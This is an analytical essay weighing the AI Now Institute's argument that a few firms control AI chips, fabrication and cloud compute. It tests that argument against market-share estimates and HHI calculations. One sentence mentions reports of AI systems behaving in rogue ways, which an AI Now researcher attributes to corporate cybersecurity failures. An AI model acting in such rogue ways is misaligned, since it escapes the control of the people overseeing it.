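# Evidence on the Concentration of AI Chips, Cloud and Computing Power, and Its Use Against Frontier-Risk Framing

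## The claim and the terms it uses

Training and running large AI models takes a great deal of computing power, and a small group of companies supplies most of it. Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent them out through their cloud businesses. Researchers at the AI Now Institute, a US research institute that studies the social effects of AI, argue from these facts that almost every AI developer depends on a few firms for chips, cloud computing and access to customers, and that AI policy should therefore begin with the power of those firms.

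AI Now and its allies usually make this argument against frontier-risk framing, which treats severe or existential danger from frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their time) as the central problem. A good deal of AI policy work adopts this framing, but they think it focuses on the wrong problem. They make a factual claim, that developers depend on a few suppliers, and a judgement about priorities, that this dependence deserves the attention hypothetical catastrophe now gets. Market data can help assess the factual claim, but it is less clear that they can do much to support the judgement, since someone could accept every figure about Nvidia's sales and still put extinction first.

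### Four texts from a small circle

Meredith Whittaker, a former Google engineer, headed AI Now when it was at New York University and later moved to the Signal Foundation, which is behind the messaging app. In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker (2021) argued that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade were "primarily the product of significantly concentrated data and compute resources" in the hands of a few large companies, not of scientific breakthroughs. Universities were one of her main concerns. She compared the industry's dominance of AI research with the military's influence in an earlier period, and warned that this dominance puts critical researchers "in a treacherous position".

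In *Computational Power and AI* (2023), Vipra and Myers West explain what compute is and who sells it, and describe it as "profoundly monopolized at key points in the supply chain". They also argue that concentration leads cloud companies to protect their position by rushing out products before they are ready and trying to lock customers in.

Vipra and Myers West briefly criticise frontier-risk framing in the guide. They observe that many people with different aims now see compute as a lever. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, wanted chip sales restricted to firms that could show safe and ethical use. Others, they write, look to export controls to reduce existential risk while "ignoring near-term harms". The footnote to that remark is a little odd, because it cites a 2022 piece on enforcing export controls for national security, from the Center for Strategic and International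 Studies, a Washington think tank. In the sentence itself, they name nobody who holds the view they criticise.

The best-known statement of the claim is *Make no mistake—AI is owned by Big Tech*, an opinion piece by Kak, Myers West and Whittaker published in MIT Technology Review on 5 December 2023. OpenAI's board had recently dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then taken him back with Microsoft's support, and the op-ed treats the episode as proof that Big Tech was in charge. The Nation's *Silicon Landlords*, a sympathetic essay from the same month, reproduces its central lines, that "there is no AI without Big Tech" and that companies that want to build base models have "little alternative to working with either Microsoft, Google, or Amazon". The op-ed limits its claim to the current paradigm of ever larger systems and allows for a very few exceptions, but people tend to drop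 these qualifications when they repeat the slogan. It lists threats to democracy, culture and individual agency, as well as the danger that one failure at a shared supplier spreads through the financial system.

*Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 3 June 2025) turned the argument into a political programme. In the executive summary, the AI Now Institute states that AI is "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech", and complains of a "misplaced focus" on whether single applications are good or bad and on "the moral quandaries of hypothetical worlds". In the closing chapter, *A Roadmap for Action*, it calls the whole matter "a fight about power, not progress" and says that the most prominent accounts of AI risk are "often disconnected from people's material realities". The institute has in mind both existential risk and "technically framed bias", so its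 complaint reaches well beyond people who worry about extinction.

The most direct attack on frontier-risk framing is in the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, a chapter about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's. The chapter argues that warnings about existential risk depict AI as all-powerful, which attracts users and investors and so strengthens the companies the warnings are about. It calls this a Streisand effect, the term for when an attempt to hide something publicises it. It also argues that depicting AI this way feeds the idea of a race with China and reduces the policy debate to a choice between speeding up and slowing down.

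All of this concerns the effects of the warnings, and a warning can have bad effects and still be correct. The passage cites no source for the Streisand effect itself. The chapter also argues that the systems are weaker than advertised, citing in part a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That survey dates from early 2025, and models have advanced a great deal since.

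AI Now has held this position through 2026, even as talk of extinction became much more common. In April its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, said Anthropic had left out details needed to check its claims about Claude Mythos, a model the company was then withholding from the public. By June, according to the AI Now Institute, she was calling the announcement "a marketing post". She objected to missing evidence, so outside testing could in principle settle the matter. In September Myers West appeared on an Al Jazeera programme about what motivates "AI apocalypse stories" and blamed an unregulated race to the bottom. The AI Now Institute's *Press Archives* record Kate Brennan in October moving a New York Times discussion "away from abstract risk", and Khlaaf in November separating real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims". AI Now does discuss dangerous model behaviour,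 but treats it as a matter of corporate negligence. In another October entry, Boyan Milanov, a research scientist at the institute, responds to reports of AI systems behaving in rogue ways by pointing to the companies' failure to apply standard cybersecurity.

Allies outside the institute can be blunter. AI researcher Timnit Gebru told Goodman, in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026), that AI companies were engaged in "a ploy for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to steer the regulators who should restrain them.

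Five people wrote the four main texts between them. Myers West is an author of three, Kak and Whittaker are authors of two each, and the 2025 report cites Whittaker's essay for its account of how the large companies came to dominate the field. Agreement among the texts therefore adds little support for their argument. The texts set out the argument, but the evidence for it has to come from data that other people collected.

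### From chip design to product

Vipra and Myers West note that "compute" can mean the number of calculations a task needs, hardware alone, or a whole stack that runs from chips and the software that programs them to cabling, servers and cooling. The claim about dependence requires the broad sense, because a developer who owns chips cannot train anything without software to program them and a building that can power and cool them. The unit for the number of calculations is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication.

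Chip design comes first. Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once, and Google and Amazon design their own AI chips. Nvidia owns no chip factory, so it pays TSMC for fabrication, the work of printing the circuits onto silicon wafers. Assembly, testing and packaging follow, during which the processor is joined to its memory. Because Nvidia depends on TSMC for fabrication, a shortage at TSMC leaves Nvidia short of chips.

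Nvidia sells the finished chips, often as part of complete servers, to the companies that run data centres. It also supplies CUDA, its proprietary software for programming the chips. Developers have written AI code around CUDA for years, so a company that switches to another maker's chips has to adapt and retest that code.

The biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Newer companies such as CoreWeave, known as neoclouds, do little except rent out AI chips. Both sell computing time to model developers, by the hour or on multi-year contracts. Some developers, such as Meta and xAI, run large data centres of their own, so they don't have to rent from a cloud company, but they still depend on the chip designer and the fabricator.

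Model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral use the machine time to build models (training) and to run them to answer users (inference). They sell subscriptions to individuals and metered access to companies that build products, such as coding assistants or software that drafts letters for a hospital. The hyperscalers also resell developers' models through their own cloud marketplaces and put AI features into office software and search engines that people already use. This is the "access to customers" part of the claim, and it gets less attention than chips, perhaps because it is harder to count.

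Google does nearly all of this itself. It designs chips, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and owns the products that deliver them to users. It has also invested in Anthropic and sells it computing power, although Anthropic's models compete with Gemini. Amazon has backed Anthropic too, and Microsoft has backed OpenAI. A supplier that competes with its customer has a motive to mistreat it that an ordinary supplier lacks, but it also has reasons to keep the customer healthy, because it earns money from the customer and may own shares in it. *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI*, a report from the British think tank Common Wealth, argues that large technology companies now get much of their control without buying other companies outright. They use venture investments to see and steer what a start-up works on, and they hand out cloud credits, which are prepaid or free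 computing that the recipient can use only on the provider's own cloud.

### Concentration, dependence and market power

Myers West summarized the claim when she said in the AI Now Institute's *How Big Tech Is Co-opting the Rising Stars of Artificial Intelligence* that any developer working at a meaningful scale will have "core dependencies on resources that are largely concentrated in only a few firms". Vipra and Myers West go further and write that the scarcity of compute gives those firms "significant market power". Such statements combine concentration, dependence and market power, which are different things, and data that prove one may provide very little evidence of the others.

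Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of every firm's percentage share:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Four equal firms give 4 × 25² = 2,500. One firm with 80 percent and two with 10 percent each give 6,400 + 100 + 100 = 6,600, and the largest firm accounts for most of that total because shares are squared. Under the 2023 merger guidelines from the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

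The HHI is calculated from market shares alone and measures only concentration. The result depends on which chips the analyst counts as part of the market. Suppose the 80-10-10 market consists of 100 chips sold to outside buyers, and a cloud company makes another 50 for its own data centres. If those 50 count, the leader's share falls from 80 to 53 percent and the HHI from 6,600 to about 4,040, even though no company's business has changed. Google's in-house chips raise this problem. A firm's shares of revenue, units and computing capacity can also differ widely in the same year.

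Dependence means that a customer has no practical alternative to a particular supplier. It can exist even in a market with a low HHI. A start-up that has built its product around one cloud company's proprietary tools may be stuck there even if ten equal rivals want its business. In other markets, one firm has most of the sales but its customers could leave within a month. When Vipra and Myers West call compute a "core dependency" of large-scale AI, they mean that AI depends on compute as an input, as bakers depend on flour. This does not show that an AI developer depends on any particular supplier.

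To show that customers depend on a firm, a researcher needs evidence of how hard it is to leave. This can come from contracts that forbid a move or make it expensive, engineers' estimates of how long it would take to transfer code and data, and the experience of customers who have tried to move. A list of who uses which cloud is weaker evidence. Google has boasted about how many AI start-ups use its cloud (Vipra and Myers West themselves advise caution about the figure), but a start-up can use two or three clouds at once, and one that uses Google's may have chosen it for its price.

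Market power is the ability to profitably hold prices above the competitive level or shut rivals out. Economists often express the pricing side as a margin, (P − c)/P, where P is the price and c is the cost of supplying one more unit. In a textbook model where firms sell an identical product and compete by choosing how much to produce, the average margin, weighted by market share, equals the HHI divided by 10,000 and then by the price elasticity of demand (the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by one percent). With an HHI of 2,500, the average margin is 25 percent of the price if the elasticity is 1, but only 10 percent if it is 2.5. If these firms instead compete on price and have plenty of spare capacity, two of them are enough to push the price down to cost, even though the HHI is then at least 5,000. A high HHI is therefore a reason to look for market power, but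 it does not establish that firms have it.

AI chips have seldom been plentiful, so high prices for them are weak evidence of market power. Prices rise in any shortage, even in a market with hundreds of sellers, as wheat prices do after a bad harvest. Stronger evidence would be a profit margin that outlasts the shortage, or conduct that makes sense only if it keeps a rival out, such as a supplier punishing customers who also buy elsewhere. Falling prices do not rule out market power, because costs may be falling faster. Estimates of the cost of training a model help explain why so few companies enter the market, but they do not show whether those that enter are overcharged.

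AI Now's researchers would probably reply that market power in this sense was never their only concern. In the AI Now Institute's *Facing a Changing Industry, AI Activists Rethink Their Strategy*, Myers West speaks of "new kinds of power that go way beyond just deepening their pockets", and the notice for the 2023 op-ed warns that Microsoft, Amazon and others will set the policy agenda for AI. This is political power, and market shares are poor evidence of it. Lobbying records, government contracts and the fate of particular bills would be better evidence. An industry can also have political power without being concentrated. Farmers' associations with thousands of small members, for example, have shaped agricultural policy in many countries.

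## Market-share estimates for AI chips and cloud services

### From lithography machines to finished chips

In their 2023 guide, Vipra and Myers West described Nvidia's lead mostly without numbers. They called the company "the undisputed market leader" in state-of-the-art AI chips and pointed to its high margins. They wrote that only three companies designed GPUs of that class, and that the other two, AMD and Intel, were at least a year behind. They gave AMD a 20 percent share of consumer GPUs, but people buy those to play video games, so the figure doesn't indicate AMD's share of the data-centre market.

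Vipra and Myers West put TSMC's share of fabrication revenue at the leading node, the newest and densest generation of chips, at roughly 70 to 80 percent, with Samsung and Intel about a year behind. Their guide is inconsistent about the size of this lead. In one place it says Samsung and TSMC both produce 3-nanometre chips, and in another it says only TSMC can. A new fabrication plant cost around $7 billion in 2017 and more than $20 billion by 2023. The guide also cites estimates that fabrication costs were rising by 11 percent a year and design costs by 24 percent, while the semiconductor market grew by 7 percent. When fixed costs grow faster than sales, a market can support fewer firms, so TSMC's lead was unlikely to be temporary.

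TSMC in turn buys its most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns onto silicon, from the Dutch company ASML. ASML is still the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Vipra and Myers West's description of ASML as the sole manufacturer of the equipment needed for state-of-the-art chips is a little too broad, since a chip factory also needs etching, deposition and inspection machines, which several other companies make.

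Epoch AI also reports that TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips. The main exception is Huawei, which accounted for roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025 and relies on a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restrict its access to TSMC. TSMC's 2023 share of 70 to 80 percent is not directly comparable because it covers all leading-node chips, including those in smartphones.

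The 2023 guide treats memory mostly as a technical limit on what a chip can do, but by late 2025 memory was also in short supply. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits next to the processor, and Epoch AI thinks the supply of this memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production at the time. A Micron executive said in December 2025 that he had not seen such a gap between demand and supply in 25 years in the industry.

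Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon compete for the same scarce inputs. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists three of them: TSMC's advanced wafers, TSMC's packaging, and high-bandwidth memory. A designer that wants to take sales from Nvidia must therefore get factory capacity from the company that makes Nvidia's chips, which can be harder during a shortage than designing a good chip. Counting chip designers thus overstates how many independent sources of chips there are.

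### Half, two-thirds or four-fifths

The share most often given for Nvidia is around 80 percent. *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (Koh, 2026), an explainer in Singapore's Straits Times, attributes this figure to unnamed industry estimates and applies it to high-end data-centre chips for training and inference. Koh doesn't say whether it is a share of revenue, chips or computing power.

Epoch AI's data give lower numbers. The five largest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia accounted for about half of the chips and over 66 percent of the computing capacity. These are the latest figures in the November 2026 edition of the overview, but they describe the market a year earlier.

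Nvidia has about half of the chips but two-thirds of the capacity because its chips are more powerful on average. If half of the chips supply 66 percent of the capacity, the other half supply 34 percent, so the average Nvidia chip has nearly twice the capacity of the average rival chip. Counting chips therefore understates Nvidia's share of capacity, the measure most buyers care about.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares different chips by converting them into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia GPU that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. A seventh-generation TPU, Google's AI chip, can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

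The rest of the gap, from 66 to about 80 percent, probably comes from chips that cloud companies design for themselves. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25 percent of the world's capacity, which puts the world total at about 20 million. TPUs account for almost 4 million of Google's H100-equivalents, or just under 20 percent of the world total. An analyst who leaves them out, on the grounds that Google was keeping them in its own data centres, would calculate Nvidia's share as 66/80, or about 82 percent. Leaving out Amazon's chips as well would raise that share further.

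The right denominator for Nvidia's market share depends on the buyer. Companies that install chips in their own buildings could not buy TPUs before Google began selling them to outsiders, so for them Nvidia's share was above 80 percent. Companies that rent computing time could use TPUs through Google's cloud and Trainium chips through Amazon's, so the 66 percent figure is more accurate for them. Most model developers rent. AI Now's general point still holds for them at the lower figure, because the alternatives that reduce Nvidia's share come mainly from Google and Amazon, two of the other companies AI Now is worried about.

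Revenue shares show how much of the industry's money goes to Nvidia, but they exaggerate its share of computing capacity. In its spending estimates, Epoch AI values Nvidia's chips at the price customers pay, but values Google's TPUs at what Google pays its suppliers, chiefly Broadcom, the US chip company that helps turn Google's designs into finished processors. The estimates therefore include Nvidia's profit but not Google's. If two chips did the same work, but one cost a cloud company $30,000 from Nvidia and the other cost Google $15,000 from Broadcom, Nvidia would account for half of the capacity and two-thirds of the spending.

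All these estimates are rough. In most of the 90 percent confidence intervals in Epoch AI's chip data, the top is about twice the bottom. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia, which reports its revenue and has disclosed shipments of its main products, and least confident about Amazon. In January 2026 it raised its estimate of TPU capacity by 36 percent, mainly because it concluded that Google had moved faster to newer generations (Epoch AI, 2026). In March it cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. Much of the uncertainty about Nvidia's share comes from uncertainty about how much its rivals have built. On the older TPU estimate, Nvidia's share of capacity would have been about 70 percent instead of 66.

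Peak arithmetic speed may also be the wrong measure for calculating market share. Running a large model requires moving a lot of data between memory and processor, and between chips, so two chips with the same peak speed can produce answers at very different rates. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold, so a company's share of one may differ from its share of the other. Epoch AI's list of the chips it counts also shows that the ownership estimates omit those Microsoft and Meta design for themselves, so Nvidia's true share is probably a little lower than the headline figure.

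Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's custom AI chips, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The third-quarter shipments equaled half the TPU capacity Google owned at the end of 2025.

The whole market was growing too, so Nvidia's share did not necessarily fall. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles about every nine months. If sales had followed that trend and reached a cumulative world total of 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, they would have been about 4 million in the last quarter of 2025 and 8 million in the third quarter of 2026. TPUs would then have been about 15 percent of new capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and 24 percent in the third, compared with just under 20 percent of everything sold by the end of 2025. This calculation is crude, and two quarters, one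 below the earlier share and one above it, are too few to show a trend. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, wrote in June that Nvidia's dominance was spreading from training into inference, where one would expect custom chips to do best.

Worldwide shares also combine two markets that export controls have partly separated. Koh notes that Chinese designers such as Huawei and Cambricon sell mainly within China. According to Epoch AI, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power there during the year before April 2026. This happened because official Nvidia exports paused. Huawei's growth therefore lowers Nvidia's global share without giving American or European developers another chip to buy.

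### CUDA and custom chips

Nvidia's CUDA software is much of the reason more buyers don't switch to rival chips, even when those chips are cheaper for the work they do. A GPU needs software that splits a calculation into thousands of small pieces and keeps every part of the chip busy. Few AI researchers write this software themselves. Most work in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls ready-made routines for common operations such as multiplying large tables of numbers. On an Nvidia chip, these routines come largely from CUDA and the libraries around it, which Nvidia and outside programmers have been tuning since 2007.

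To use another maker's chip, a developer needs an equivalent set of routines. Equivalents of the common routines usually exist, but it is harder to replace unusual routines that the developer wrote for its own models, and making everything run as fast as before takes a long time. Koh writes that when a firm builds its products on CUDA, its entire codebase is tied to Nvidia, even when rival hardware is cheaper or faster. "Entire" is probably too strong for a company that works mostly in PyTorch. Vipra and Myers West explain that PyTorch runs on many kinds of hardware, though it isn't optimised for any particular chip.

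In 2023, Vipra and Myers West listed several attempts to reduce dependence on Nvidia's CUDA software. OpenAI had released Triton, an open-source alternative for writing fast routines, but it then worked only on Nvidia's GPUs. AMD's software, ROCm, was far behind CUDA. MosaicML, an AI start-up, had brought the performance of AMD's chips close to that of Nvidia's, though it was unclear whether this would hold for very large models. Vipra and Myers West expected switching costs to stay at least moderately high even after rivals caught up, but thought switching would be easier for companies with their own software, such as OpenAI.

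That forecast has held up well. The companies that have reduced their reliance on Nvidia are mostly very large ones that can afford engineers to rewrite and retune their code. Google has used TPUs for years. In *Chasing the AI Cloud in Europe*, a study for the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, Saari and Wu (2026) cite the fact that Google trained Gemini 3 on TPUs as a sign that these chips are emerging as an alternative to GPUs. But they still say that the vast majority of AI chips are GPUs, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's count, in which Nvidia has only about half of the units and AMD has one of the smaller shares.

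A bigger change came when Google started selling TPUs to other companies. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic would take at least 1 million of them, which Anthropic and Google confirmed in October 2025. SemiAnalysis also named Meta as a large customer. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom was also shipping the first custom chip for OpenAI in September 2026. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* puts Broadcom's AI chip revenue for the quarter at $16.7 billion, up 221 percent from a year earlier, with $21.7 billion expected the next quarter.

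Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors that the newest TPU matches or beats Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPU. His company sells the TPU, so his comparison is weak evidence about performance. Orders are better evidence, because a developer that orders a million chips has presumably tested them first. They also show that the largest developers aren't locked into CUDA. SemiAnalysis argues that a buyer gains from TPUs before turning one on, presumably because a credible threat to leave Nvidia helps it bargain for a lower price. If so, custom chips could hold down Nvidia's prices without changing its market share much.

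Smaller developers cannot order a million chips or commission their own, and they have fewer engineers to spare for moving code. They can rent Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips by the hour, but code tuned for one of these chips is harder to run anywhere else. Vipra and Myers West wrote in 2023 that some AI companies were hesitant to use cloud providers' own chips for fear of being locked in. For a small firm, custom chips may therefore replace dependence on Nvidia with dependence on a hyperscaler. OpenAI's chip is a partial exception, since a model developer ordered it for its own use, but OpenAI is not a small firm.

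### Nvidia's largest customers

According to Epoch AI, Nvidia disclosed several times up to January 2026 that its top four or five customers supplied about half of its data-centre revenue. That averages 10 to 12.5 percent per customer. Epoch AI uses these disclosures to estimate purchases by Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, but the five companies correspond only loosely to Nvidia's top customers. *AI Chip Owners* explains that chip sellers record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which can be a company that assembles servers for another buyer.

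Nvidia gets half of its revenue from a handful of customers, and Google and Amazon already make chips that could replace Nvidia's in much of their work. The risk of losing such customers is ordinarily a good reason to doubt Nvidia's market power, but it is a weaker one during a shortage, because any chip one buyer refuses can go to another. Observers cited by Vipra and Myers West believed in 2023 that Nvidia was giving its largest allocations of H100s to small cloud firms and limiting supplies to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which were working on their own chips. If they were right, Nvidia could risk displeasing its largest customers at that time, and it evidently considered them enough of a threat to build up their competitors.

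Large buyers can bargain with Nvidia in a way that small ones can't. If Microsoft gets a discount on GPUs, a start-up that rents them from Microsoft benefits only if competition in the cloud market forces Microsoft to pass the discount on.

### Shares of general cloud spending

Citing the trade press, Vipra and Myers West put Amazon's share of the cloud computing market at 32 percent in the first quarter of 2023, Microsoft's at 23 percent and Google's at 10 percent. They put Oracle, which they call a surprise success with AI start-ups, at 5 percent. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were still the three largest cloud companies in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

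These percentages can mislead about AI computing because they cover spending on cloud services of all kinds. If a hospital stores its records on Amazon's servers, or a retailer runs its website there, the bill counts towards Amazon's 32 percent even if no AI is involved. The figures also leave out a lot of AI computing. They exclude Meta, one of the world's largest owners of AI chips, because it has no cloud division.

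Saari and Wu separate the conventional cloud from the AI cloud, which trains and runs AI models on different equipment. Conventional data centres use mainly general-purpose processors and draw 12 to 15 kilowatts for each rack of servers. AI data centres draw 100 to 150 kilowatts a rack, and the newest systems may need 600 or more. They also need liquid cooling, while conventional data centres can use air. AI hardware loses its value in about two to six years, compared with five to ten for ordinary servers. A company can't turn a hall of ordinary servers into an AI data centre just by swapping the chips, so its share of the conventional market is a poor guide to how much AI computing it can offer. Experience in running data centres and existing customers surely help, but the company still needs the power connection.

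For Europe, Saari and Wu cite an estimate that US hyperscalers have 70 percent of the cloud market and European companies such as OVHcloud, Hetzner and IONOS have 15 percent. This estimate, too, is for conventional cloud. They say data is lacking on neoclouds in particular, including their strategies, suppliers and ability to compete, and they examine 19 European AI cloud providers to fill part of the gap.

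Data on the AI cloud as a whole seem nearly as thin. Epoch AI can only infer, from their general size and their chips, that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are "almost certainly" the top three AI clouds as well. It finds that hyperscalers use their AI chips in three main ways: renting them to customers, training and running models in their own laboratories, and powering products such as search and advertising. It describes the ranking of the three as "quite unclear". Nobody can calculate a company's share of the rental market without knowing how many of its chips are for rent. Statements about the cloud companies' control of AI computing therefore tend to rely either on general cloud spending or on estimates of who owns the chips, which are more relevant.

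### Who owns AI computing capacity

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024. This is probably the best single number in support of AI Now's factual claim. It covers only AI chips, including those the hyperscalers designed themselves. By this estimate, ownership became more concentrated while investors were investing heavily in newer companies.

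Google owns the largest share of the world's AI computing capacity, at 25 percent. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* finds that in-house TPUs provide around three quarters of Google's capacity, while the other hyperscalers rely mostly on Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies together own just over 5 percent of the world's capacity, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers. This figure excludes smuggled chips, for which Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025. Including them would raise China's holdings from roughly 1 million to about 1.7 million, or around 8 percent of the world's capacity. The American companies would still lead if the number of smuggled H100-equivalents matched the highest estimate, 1.6 million.

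Epoch AI counts chips by owner rather than by user, so it credits chips rented by a model developer to the cloud company. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use and therefore hardly appear in the ownership data. Hyperscalers also rent from other companies. Meta has signed deals with Google and CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and then rents it out to its own customers. A significant minority of the world's chips belongs to various other owners whose holdings are hard to determine.

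The data on use are rougher, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only around 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. A great deal of AI computing therefore goes to systems other than frontier models, such as those that choose which posts and advertisements people see on Facebook or YouTube. The 71 percent is an estimate of how much computing the five companies control, and a large part of that computing was never available to start-ups at any price.

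It also complicates the idea that scarce computing leaves model developers no choice. If Google or Meta could earn more by renting chips to a developer than by using them to rank advertisements, it would probably rent some out, and Google does sell capacity to Anthropic. But each company decides how to use its chips, and a developer has to offer more than the company earns by using them for advertising, which Epoch AI thinks is probably very lucrative.

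The ownership data are stronger evidence of dependence on hyperscalers as a group than of dependence on any single company. In 2023, Vipra and Myers West described Microsoft as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider for training and inference. Epoch AI reports that by 2026 OpenAI got its computing mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Both were also considering investing in their own computing capacity. A developer with two or three suppliers can use the competition between them to negotiate, which OpenAI could not do in 2023. But OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the richest start-ups in history, and four of their five suppliers are hyperscalers.

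Most AI developers rent computing power. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only major company devoted purely to developing AI that owned most of the computing power it used, according to Epoch AI. But outside investors or data-centre developers owned part of some of xAI's sites.

### The HHI at each stage

The three cloud shares from 2023 give 32² + 23² + 10² = 1,024 + 529 + 100 = 1,653. How much the other 35 percent of the market adds depends on how many firms share it. If no other firm has more than 5 percent, the most it can add is 7 × 25 = 175, from seven firms at 5 percent each. That would bring the total to 1,828, just over the 1,800 threshold in the current US guidelines. The true figure was probably a little under the threshold, because reaching it would require nearly all of the remaining business to belong to firms with close to 5 percent each.

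This deserves little weight. The published shares are whole numbers, and if all three were half a point higher before rounding, the sum for the leaders would be 1,719 instead of 1,653. The previous guidelines, from 2010, set the threshold at 2,500, well above anything these shares could produce. The broad result also doesn't depend on the 2023 shares being exact today. If Amazon had since lost four points and Microsoft and Google had each gained two, the sum for the three would be 1,553.

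The choice of territory matters more. In Europe, where the US hyperscalers have 70 percent by the estimate Saari and Wu cite, an equal split among Amazon, Microsoft and Google would give 1,633. Dividing it in proportion to their 2023 worldwide shares gives 1,917, which is above the threshold before counting any other provider. Many European customers have legal or political reasons to keep data in Europe, so Europe may be the more sensible market to measure.

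The result for chips is much less sensitive to the choice of estimate. If one firm has 80 percent of the market, the HHI is at least 80² = 6,400. At 66 percent the minimum is 4,356, and at 50 percent it is 2,500. The leader's share would have to fall below about 42 percent before the HHI could drop under 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market. The choice of denominator changes how concentrated the chip market looks, but it is highly concentrated with any of the denominators.

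The table uses the same calculation for each stage. It includes only the firms listed, so the true values are somewhat higher in most rows.

| Market | Shares of the largest firms, in percent | HHI from these firms alone | Source of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML 100 | 10,000 | Epoch AI |
| High-end data-centre AI chips, 2026 | Nvidia about 80 | 6,400 | Koh |
| Leading-node fabrication revenue, 2023 | TSMC 70 to 80 | 4,900 to 6,400 | Vipra and Myers West |
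| AI computing capacity by chip designer, end of 2025 | Nvidia 66 | 4,356 | Epoch AI |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three makers, if they supply all of it equally | 3,333 | Epoch AI |
| Number of AI chips shipped, to end of 2025 | Nvidia about 50 | 2,500 | Epoch AI |
| General cloud services, early 2023 | Amazon 32, Microsoft 23, Google 10 | 1,653 | Vipra and Myers West |
| Ownership of AI computing capacity, end of 2025 | Google 25, four others 46 together | At least 1,154 | Epoch AI and Epoch AI |

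In the last row, five companies own 71 percent of the world's AI computing, yet the market looks only moderately concentrated. Google's 25 percent contributes 625 to the total. If the other four divide their 46 percent equally, each has 11.5 percent and together they add 529. Even if one of the four had 25 percent, another 21 and the last two nothing, the five companies would total only 1,691. The total stays low because no firm is far ahead of the rest. Five large owners could compete hard with one another, and competition authorities examine whether they do more closely in their market studies.

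AI Now's language fits some stages of the supply chain much better than others. Its 2023 guide calls key points in the chain "monopolized", which is literally true of EUV machines, nearly true of advanced fabrication and arguable for AI chips. The word does not fit cloud services, which are an oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers. The slogan that Big Tech owns AI is harder to defend from these estimates, because ASML and TSMC dominate the two most concentrated stages, and neither sells AI models or runs a cloud.

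The index also treats every stage as a separate market, so it understates the market power of a company like Google that operates at nearly all of them. The table row showing Google's 10 percent share of general cloud spending in 2023 doesn't account for its 25 percent share of AI computing capacity or for its chips and models.

Shared suppliers cause the opposite mistake, because a concentration index for one stage can fall while dependence on a supplier at an earlier stage stays the same. Suppose Google's TPUs took half of Nvidia's share of computing capacity. Nvidia would fall from 66 percent to 33, Google would rise from about 20 to 53, and their combined contribution to the HHI would fall from about 4,750 to 3,900. TSMC would still make both companies' chips, mostly in Taiwan, and an earthquake or blockade there would cut off both.

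## Estimates of what it costs to train a frontier model

In their 2023 guide, AI Now researchers Vipra and Myers West use training costs to explain why a developer needs a large technology company behind it. They put the final training run, which produces the finished model, at $500,000 to $4.6 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 and about $50 million for GPT-4. They say GPT-4 probably cost more than $100 million once earlier trial runs are included. They also cite a projection that computing costs would exceed US GDP by 2037 if models kept growing along the same path.

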